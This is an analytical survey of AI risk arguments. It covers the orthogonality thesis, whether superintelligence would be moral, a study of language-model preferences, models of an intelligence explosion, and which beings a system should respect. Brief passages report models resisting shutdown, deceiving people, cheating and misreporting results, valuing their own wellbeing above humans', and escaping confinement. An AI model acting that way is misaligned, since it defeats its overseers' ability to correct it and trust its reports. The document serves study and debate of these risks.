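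If Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate without a desire, no discovery about morality could move a system that had no desire to be moral. That would support Bostrom's thesis, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a system could become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that skill at planning is what would make a machine powerful. A blog essay from Oxford University Press (2015) adds that Kant's argument, even if sound, applies only to agents with conscious goals and values, and a machine might be superb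 at getting results without them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair. If the thesis is true, superintelligence isn't guaranteed to be good, but a system's actual goals still depend on how people build it.

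### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument that AI could cause a catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders mean general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, when they claim that people couldn't control a superintelligence, but they mean only skill at reaching goals when they claim that it could have any goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a system that surpassed people at everything should be able to do so too.

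Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the argument expect it to resist shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot would, and to consider robbing a bank so that it can bribe its opponent to lose. To consider such plans, the program has to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

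Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could consider the thought that something matters more than winning, but would reject it. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs, and if "matters more" means "wins more games", the thought is false. The program needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and its only standard is its present goal. It would change that goal only in unusual circumstances, such as when a stronger machine threatened to stop it from winning unless it did.

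This reply works for a system with one fixed goal, but Häggström admits that it is partly circular, because whether an intelligent system can keep such a goal is part of the dispute. A language model trained on many kinds of task may have a mix of aims, and it could use some of them to criticise others, as people do. But nothing guarantees that this process would lead to kindness. Häggström, using an idea from Stuart Armstrong, compares the two sides by how many goals such reflection could end at. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could end at almost any goal, while on the optimistic view it could end only at the morally correct one. There might also be a few possible end points, in which case developers would have to start the system close to a good one.

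### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Reasoning could make the Go program drop a murderous plan only if two claims are true. The first, moral realism, is that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals. The second, moral internalism, is that knowing such a truth gives an agent a motive to act on it. Häggström adds that an intelligent enough agent must be able to find these truths, but the optimist's larger problem is motivation. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by Chalmers and David Bourget, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 35% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 30% favoured its denial.

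The argument depends on internalism, the view that anyone who knows an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. If internalism is false, a superintelligence could know for certain that cruelty is objectively wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. Similarly, a smuggler may know customs law better than most customs officers and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught.

Weak internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it, wouldn't help the optimist much either. People regularly act against such motives when they want something else more, and the optimist needs the moral motive to be stronger than the system's competing motives. Internalists could say that a system unmoved by cruelty hasn't really judged it to be wrong. Even then, the system could predict exactly which acts people would condemn and use those predictions to deceive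 them.

The moral truth might also be bad for people. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A system that obeyed it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and animals. The optimist therefore also has to show that the true morality protects human beings, which neither realism nor internalism implies.

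*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, tries to connect knowing with wanting by treating the recognition of value as part of intelligence. It claims that a mind able to see the efficiency of a honeycomb must also see what conduct is good, and would therefore preserve humanity. One reader objected that a superintelligence could recognise elegance even if elegance doesn't make anything valuable. The honeycomb example supports this objection, because hexagonal cells save wax, which is useful to an animal that wants to store honey, but their geometry doesn't give anyone a reason to want honey.

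### The human record

Both sides use people as evidence, since people are the only highly intelligent agents with a long history. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) writes that intelligence and moral competence seem connected because someone who learns and reasons better should, other things being equal, learn and reason better about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of Germany's leading scientists were Jewish, and the regime drove them out, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose it. The Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark backed Hitler enthusiastically. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates.

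The widening of moral concern over the centuries is better evidence. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, most countries gave women the vote during the twentieth century, and many now punish cruelty to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning helped cause such changes, because the reasons a person gives others for respecting his interests also apply to theirs. However, people's brains hardly changed in that time. The changes also took political campaigns, slave revolts and new economic conditions, so they show more about what societies can learn than about what a cleverer individual would do.

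Animals fared very differently over the same period. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered fewer than 7 billion chickens in 1961, about two per person, and now slaughter more than 70 billion a year, about nine per person. People used their intelligence to develop the better breeding, feed and drugs that made this possible. Industrial farming kept growing even as scientists learned more about what animals can feel. For anyone wondering how a superintelligence might treat people, this is the more worrying part of the record, because animals could neither bargain nor revolt.

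Professional ethicists don't reliably act on their moral conclusions either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Better moral reasoning may well have changed the ethicists' opinions, but they were not detectably less likely than the non-philosophers to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

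Thompson (2025), in *Solace*, extends the optimistic reading to machines. An AI consultant who formerly advised the families of gifted children, he claims that cleverer people and cleverer models are both kinder. He cites scores on the Defining Issues Test, which measures how people reason about moral dilemmas. GPT-3 scored about 30 and GPT-4 about 56, while the university average was 44. These scores show that the later model was better at recognising good moral arguments, but not that it would act on them, just as the ethicists' opinions didn't predict what they ate. Thompson also discusses the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167 and killed three people. By blaming childhood trauma, he concedes that high intelligence doesn't prevent atrocity.

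### Whether coherent goals lead to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers an argument that doesn't require moral facts that can motivate. It starts from the difficulty of stating a goal. A developer who tells a system to maximise paperclips hasn't said whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody will ever use. No one could settle every such case in advance, so the system has to learn what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by adjusting its aims and beliefs until they fit together. People do something similar when they work out what they want from life.

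A system needs its later versions to cooperate if its plans are to be coherent, so it has to treat their aims as continuous with its own. Since software can be copied, split and rewritten, no sharp line separates a later version of the system from a separate successor. Petersen argues that the system's aims are also continuous with those of its designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper, and through them with everyone else's. A system that tried to make its goals cohere with all of these aims would be doing something very close to ethics.

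The step back from later versions to designers is the hardest to accept. A system has a reason to care what its later versions want, because they could ruin its plans, but its designers' past wishes can't. Grown children often know what their parents hoped for and choose something else, and this doesn't make them incoherent. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering.

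Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Each step of his argument may be plausible, but the doubts add up. If six steps are each 82% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all six are true is about 30%. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to state exactly, such as making as many paperclips as possible of one precise alloy, size and shape. A system with such a goal would have nothing to learn about it, and he thinks that system would still put people in serious trouble.

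### What larger models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of coherence in 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first wouldn't look like a preference. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose the most informative comparisons.

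The researchers then looked for a set of utilities, numbers expressing how much a model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ*ₓ* and a variance σ*ₓ*², and modelled the probability that it is preferred to *y* as

Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*)/√(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The better this formula fits, the more the model's choices resemble those of an agent with a consistent ranking.

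Larger models were more decisive, and their choices were more consistent. One test measured how often a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

The models' preferences were consistent, but they did not show equal concern for everyone. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models also had more similar preferences. Models trained on much the same text would probably grow alike whether or not they were approaching the moral truth, so this similarity is weak evidence that they were.

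The ten-to-one figure could reflect either a strong preference or a slight one. To calculate such rates, the researchers modelled the utility of *N* lives as *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* reflects how strongly utility depends on the number of lives and *b* depends on whose lives they are. If *a* is the same for two groups, ten lives in one equal one life in the other when their *b* values differ by *a* ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. With every variance set to 1, the model then picks one favoured life over one life from the other group 95% of the time if *a* is 1, but only 56% of the time if *a* is 0.1. The exchange rate is ten to one in both cases, but in the second a slight preference produces it because the number of lives barely affects the model's choices.

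Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how a question was presented could considerably change models' stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on what models said they preferred, and a model may act differently when given a task.

The result still counts against the idea that consistency is enough to produce good values. It is weaker evidence against Petersen's argument, which concerns a system that deliberately reconciles its goals with other people's, and no model in the study was a superintelligence. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training it to match those of a citizen assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in scenarios the training had not covered, so at least some of a model's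 values depend on what its developers train it to prefer.

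## How fast AI systems could pass human ability

If a system's values depend on its training, developers need time to find out what they have trained into it and to correct their mistakes. Faster progress leaves them less time. Suppose a company takes three months to discover that its newest model deceives people. If AI research runs ten times as fast as it does today, the company will have made two and a half years of progress at today's pace by then, and the deceptive model may have done much of that research.

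### Why speed matters

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timetable, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

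This acceleration matters mainly because people wouldn't speed up too. Forethought compares it to a century in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Defences would also speed up unevenly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are among the paper's co-authors.

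Some of the danger is specific to AI. Ord notes that when each model is much more capable than the last, society has fewer models of intermediate ability to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares already doubt that lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones, and a larger gap between the two makes that doubt more reasonable. A model with bad aims could also corrupt every later model it helps build. Anthropic describes a more gradual version, in which rare faults compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

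Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research. It would help most with work that computers can do, such as searching a model for hidden flaws, and less with work that depends on people, such as passing a law or monitoring a model's behavior in a hospital for months.

People could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions gradually stop depending on people, could take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one attempt at the first system strong enough to defeat them. If they are right, slower progress would give developers more time to prepare but no second attempt. Slow progress matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control, which assumes that organisations have time to learn from AI's failures.

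### The feedback loop

The main reason to expect a sudden acceleration is still Good's argument that machines able to design machines can improve their own successors. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the AI research workforce as they get better and faster at research. That workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements, such as better training methods, because these can quickly feed back into research. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip may take years to manufacture in quantity.

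The workforce could become enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers, with a possible error of about ten times in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that systems as good as the best researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models. Copies of one model might also tend to have the same ideas, in which case they would be worth less than their number suggests.

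AI systems already do part of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In 2023, the best systems could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds. Today's best systems complete some that take experts hours or days. But they also disobey instructions, cheat and misreport their results, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete. Extrapolating from recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

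### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues name four things that could weaken the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes.

Returns diminish because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard economic model of progress,

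d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and its effective workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Then *E* is a multiple of *A*, and for some constant *c*,

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

The percentage growth rate rises as the software improves if the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, is above 1. They take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for growth to accelerate. But the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1.

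From these figures, Chan and colleagues calculate how soon progress could become ten times as fast. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the present rate, nine doublings take

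4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

or about a year and a half. Researchers would by then need only about five weeks for what now takes a year.

The year and a half begins when AI systems can do all of the research, which they cannot do yet. The calculation also assumes that the returns stay the same, that computing power and data never run short, and that software twice as good is worth twice as many researchers. Some of these assumptions could instead make the estimate too long, since a much more capable system might make discoveries that no number of weaker ones would.

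The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. But an error in λ would matter much less than an error in the ratio. If λ is only 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If the ratio is below 1, there is no acceleration. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so their method may credit researchers with progress that faster computers made possible. If so, the true ratio is lower than their estimate.

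Computing power could also become a limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but better software might be enough if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at a large scale. Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to settle this.

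The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers can overcome this limit with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. This is partly true of AI research too, where a system can change a training method and measure the result. Progress in biology might still depend on slow and expensive experiments.

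Any task that AI can't do will hold back the work that depends on it. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The company could have AI systems review the code too, which would remove the delay but also a chance for a person to notice that something was wrong.

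Some processes take a long time no matter how good the researchers are. A large training run can last three months or more. Developers can make runs more efficient, or keep improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much time this could save.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software is consistent with the evidence. They say AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start one, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

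### The mathematics of runaway growth

Ord examines the most extreme possibilities, starting from a common equation for growth that feeds on itself:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

Here *A* is a measure of capability, *k* sets the pace, and *r* determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* goes to infinity at a definite date. Starting from *A* = 1, with *k* = 1 per year, the solution is

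*A*(*t*) = [1 − (*r* − 1)*t*]^(−1/(*r* − 1)),

which diverges after 1/(*r* − 1) years. That is 2 years if *r* is 1.5 and 5 years if *r* is 1.2.

| Years from the start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 400 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 | Already diverged |

Much of the growth comes just before the end. When *r* is 1.5, capability takes a year and a half to reach 16, then less than five more months to reach 400. The first year could seem fairly ordinary to people watching.

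Chan and colleagues also use the letter *r*, but for the ratio λ/β, while Ord's *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but they aren't interchangeable when calculating how fast. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Anyone who put the ratio into Ord's equation by mistake would predict divergence after two years instead of five.

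Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite in reality. He sees the equation as a model that might fit for a while and then fail, and he makes two corrections to it. One is that growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date, as in the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, where log is the natural logarithm. If *A* starts at 2 and time is in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Growth might follow this equation if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, because they learned from one another.

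The other correction concerns what Ord calls generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to build a better system before it can help with the next one. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't diverge. Capability can diverge only if the rounds keep getting shorter quickly enough. If the first takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the previous one, infinitely many fit into a year.

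Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI systems can shrink almost to zero. He considers it more plausible that it would fall to some minimum, after which growth would be exponential, only much faster than today, until it reached a ceiling. If the minimum were one month and each generation were 50% better than the last, capability would grow about 130-fold a year. Ord says that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, could be dangerous because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

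Another limitation of the models is that *A* often measures efficiency. As *A* grows, a company can run more copies of a system on the same computers, but each copy is no cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion. It would not by itself take any system past human ability, although a vast number of copies working as AI researchers might find out how to build one more capable than humans.

### The sceptics

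In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. The paper criticises the strong claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This would require rapid growth to continue through many doublings, so showing that it has begun is not enough.

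Thorstad cites population growth as a warning from history. A 1960 study found that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it continued to grow as it had. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also expects AI research to run into diminishing returns, as other fields have. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chips kept improving at a steady pace only because companies devoted far more labour and money to them.

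The chip example also supports Thorstad's opponents, because it shows that enough extra researchers can make up for ideas that are harder to find, and the feedback loop is supposed to supply those researchers automatically. The equation that Chan and colleagues use already includes Thorstad's point, as β, so they disagree with him partly about the value of β, for which the estimates are poor. Thorstad has a stronger case when he says that the burden of proof lies with those who expect growth to continue through many orders of magnitude.

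Anything that doubles every two years grows about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and people have claimed growth of that size for machine intelligence. Thorstad also asks for a definition of intelligence that would make such a claim true and still support the conclusions people draw from it. The efficiency figures above are hard to interpret for the same reason. If software quality keeps doubling every 4.5 months, it will improve a thousandfold in under four years, but nobody knows how much more intelligent that would make a system.

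François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a mind can only be intelligent in relation to its surroundings. Like Grace, he thought people owe most of their ability to their civilisation. A machine with a superior brain would still be limited by what its surroundings let it learn and do. Chollet also observed that science has been improving itself for centuries, since discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods. Yet in his view it has progressed at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of people and amount of money devoted to it have grown exponentially.

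Both observations are useful, but Ord's work suggests a problem with the second, because whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The time people take to grow up and train as scientists has also limited the pace of science, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers to run the copy. Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to answer. AI systems can do much of their research inside a computer, but they would still need the outside world for chips, electricity and most knowledge of biology or politics.

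Even if Thorstad and Chollet are both right about the extreme scenario, people might not be safe. A system wouldn't need to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice to escape human control. A few years of unusually fast progress might be enough, before the slowdown that the sceptics expect.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development that AI systems complete on their own, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so an outside check would be valuable.

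A company can hand a quarter of its work to AI without making progress much faster if the remaining work limits the pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its earlier assessment of Claude Mythos, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing.

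Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, takes the gain to mean that staff work as though they were four times as fast. On that reading, the estimate implies that staff would have to work about forty times as fast to double the pace of progress, but Redwood thinks five times would probably be enough. Staff who really were four times as productive would then already be close to doubling the pace, and Redwood says such a gain would radically shorten its forecasts. The lack of a doubling may therefore mean that other parts of research severely hold back progress, or that the reported gain is too high.

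Nine economists have tried to measure how far the feedback loop is from sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

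Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The returns to research are the ratio λ/β in Chan and colleagues' model. In that model, the other two numbers multiply to 1 under full automation, so the outcome depends only on the ratio. While people still do much of the work, better AI adds less to the total effort, and the product of all three numbers can be below 1 even when the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1.4, the other two numbers have to multiply to more than about 0.71 for the full product to exceed 1.

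Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold rate. The actual figure has been rising. Chan and colleagues rely on this paper when they say that the threshold has not been reached, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

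The inputs to the calculation are very uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, across the whole process of building a model, range from about 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled every year, the returns to research would be about 1.1 on the lower estimate and 2.1 on the higher. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In its *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

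Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could accelerate and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power used by that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would therefore speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

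AI progress might also speed up only in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems would then pass human ability in some fields long before others. Chan and colleagues suggest that this could give society more time to respond. This unevenness would give less protection if computer security were one of the early fields, since a system could use that skill to escape the computers that confine it.

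Researchers who build these systems disagree about what to expect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence above existed. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

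Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and chose some because they had published on self-improving AI, so the numbers do not measure what AI researchers in general believe. The split between companies and universities is more informative, though it has two plausible explanations. One is that people at the companies see new systems first and have watched earlier objections fail. The other is that they work for businesses that gain from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them.

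If an intelligence explosion began, outsiders might not recognise it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. Ord argues that measurements over a few months can't settle whether growth diverges, because mathematically that depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress. He suggests that companies report how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

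## Whose lives a system should respect

Even with plenty of time, developers would have to decide which beings a system should respect. "Respect for living beings" could mean at least four different values, and a powerful system would treat the world differently depending on which one it held.

### Four values

The narrowest view is that a system should respect only human lives. Kant came close to this. He held that only rational beings matter for their own sake, and that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another.

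Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that all sentient beings deserve equal consideration, so a given amount of suffering counts the same whoever feels it. Equal consideration doesn't require giving animals every human right, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. Singer also adds interests together, so in his view a large enough benefit to many beings can justify harming a few.

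Tom Regan rejected that last step. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that every "subject of a life" has rights, meaning any individual with desires, memories, some sense of its own future, and a life that can go well or badly for it. His clearest examples were normal mammals over a year old. He thought all subjects of a life have equal value, and that nobody may harm one merely because others would gain more.

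The theologian Albert Schweitzer extended concern to everything alive, an attitude he called reverence for life. Paul Taylor defended a similar view in *Respect for Nature* (1986). A tree feels nothing, but it grows, heals and reproduces in its own way, so things can go well or badly for it. Taylor thought this was enough to make the tree matter morally, and he denied that humans are superior to other organisms.

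*Moral circle explosion* (Sebo, 2022) describes philosophers as gradually correcting two kinds of error about which beings matter morally. Many once believed that only rational agents matter, and many now accept that sentience is enough. Many also believed that only vertebrates can be sentient, and now think that many invertebrates can be too. An AI system that permanently adopted the views of one period could preserve both kinds of error.

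### The mosquito case

Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Suppose a health ministry asks a powerful AI system to plan how to eradicate *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the mosquito species that spread malaria. One possible method is a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported a gene drive that made females with two copies sterile and wiped out caged populations within eleven generations.

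A system that cared only about humans would check whether losing the mosquito could hurt people, for example by damaging fisheries or letting a worse insect take its place. If not, it would eradicate the mosquito by the cheapest and most reliable method. By the same reasoning, it could eradicate any other species that harmed people more than it benefited them.

A system with Singer's value would first have to estimate whether mosquitoes can suffer. Theories of consciousness disagree about which creatures are sentient, and *Ethics without sentience* lists Sebo and Jonathan Birch among the philosophers who recommend precaution in such cases. Suppose that saving one child by spraying insecticide means killing 10 million mosquitoes, that each has a 10% chance of being sentient, and that a sentient mosquito's death is a millionth as bad as the child's. The expected harm to mosquitoes is then

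10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 1,

which exactly equals the harm of losing the child. These figures are invented, and changing any of them tenfold would decide the matter. The gene drive largely avoids the problem because it works by preventing births, so this system would probably choose it over spraying.

Regan's value would also permit the gene drive, since a mosquito is very unlikely to be a subject of a life. The system would have to consider bats that eat mosquitoes. It would also have to refuse to infect captive monkeys to develop a malaria vaccine, however many children the vaccine might save, though many people would accept such experiments.

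On the widest view, every living organism matters, including each mosquito and malaria parasite. This view still allows medicine. Schweitzer killed germs to save his patients, though he regretted having to, and Taylor allowed people to kill organisms that endanger them if nothing less harmful would work. Without this exception for self-defence, a system that held the view couldn't treat an infection. With the exception, it would first try nets, drugs and vaccines, or a gene drive that only stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite, and would eradicate the mosquito species only if these failed.

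Any of the four values could therefore lead a system to approve the ministry's plan, so a developer couldn't tell from the approval alone which one the system held.

### What people would want if they knew more

Whoever picks one of these values might pick wrongly, and a superintelligence could make the mistake permanent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a way to avoid making the choice in advance. He imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would consider which box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

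Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humanity. The system predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it acts where those wishes agree. If Fred wants to kill a man he hates but also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, the system would not count the killing as something he really wants.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if it predicted that people's wiser selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can yet understand, it might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill the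 world with them. If it couldn't predict what people would want, it should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, calls it far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. It also explains why the system would consult only people who are now alive, and it gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

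- People could be wrong to think that mammals matter. If they are right, their wiser selves will protect mammals anyway.
- Extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. They might outvote people and choose to rule over other suffering animals.
- Some people don't care about animals, and it would be unfair to them to settle the question in advance. Those who do care can use their share of influence to protect animals.

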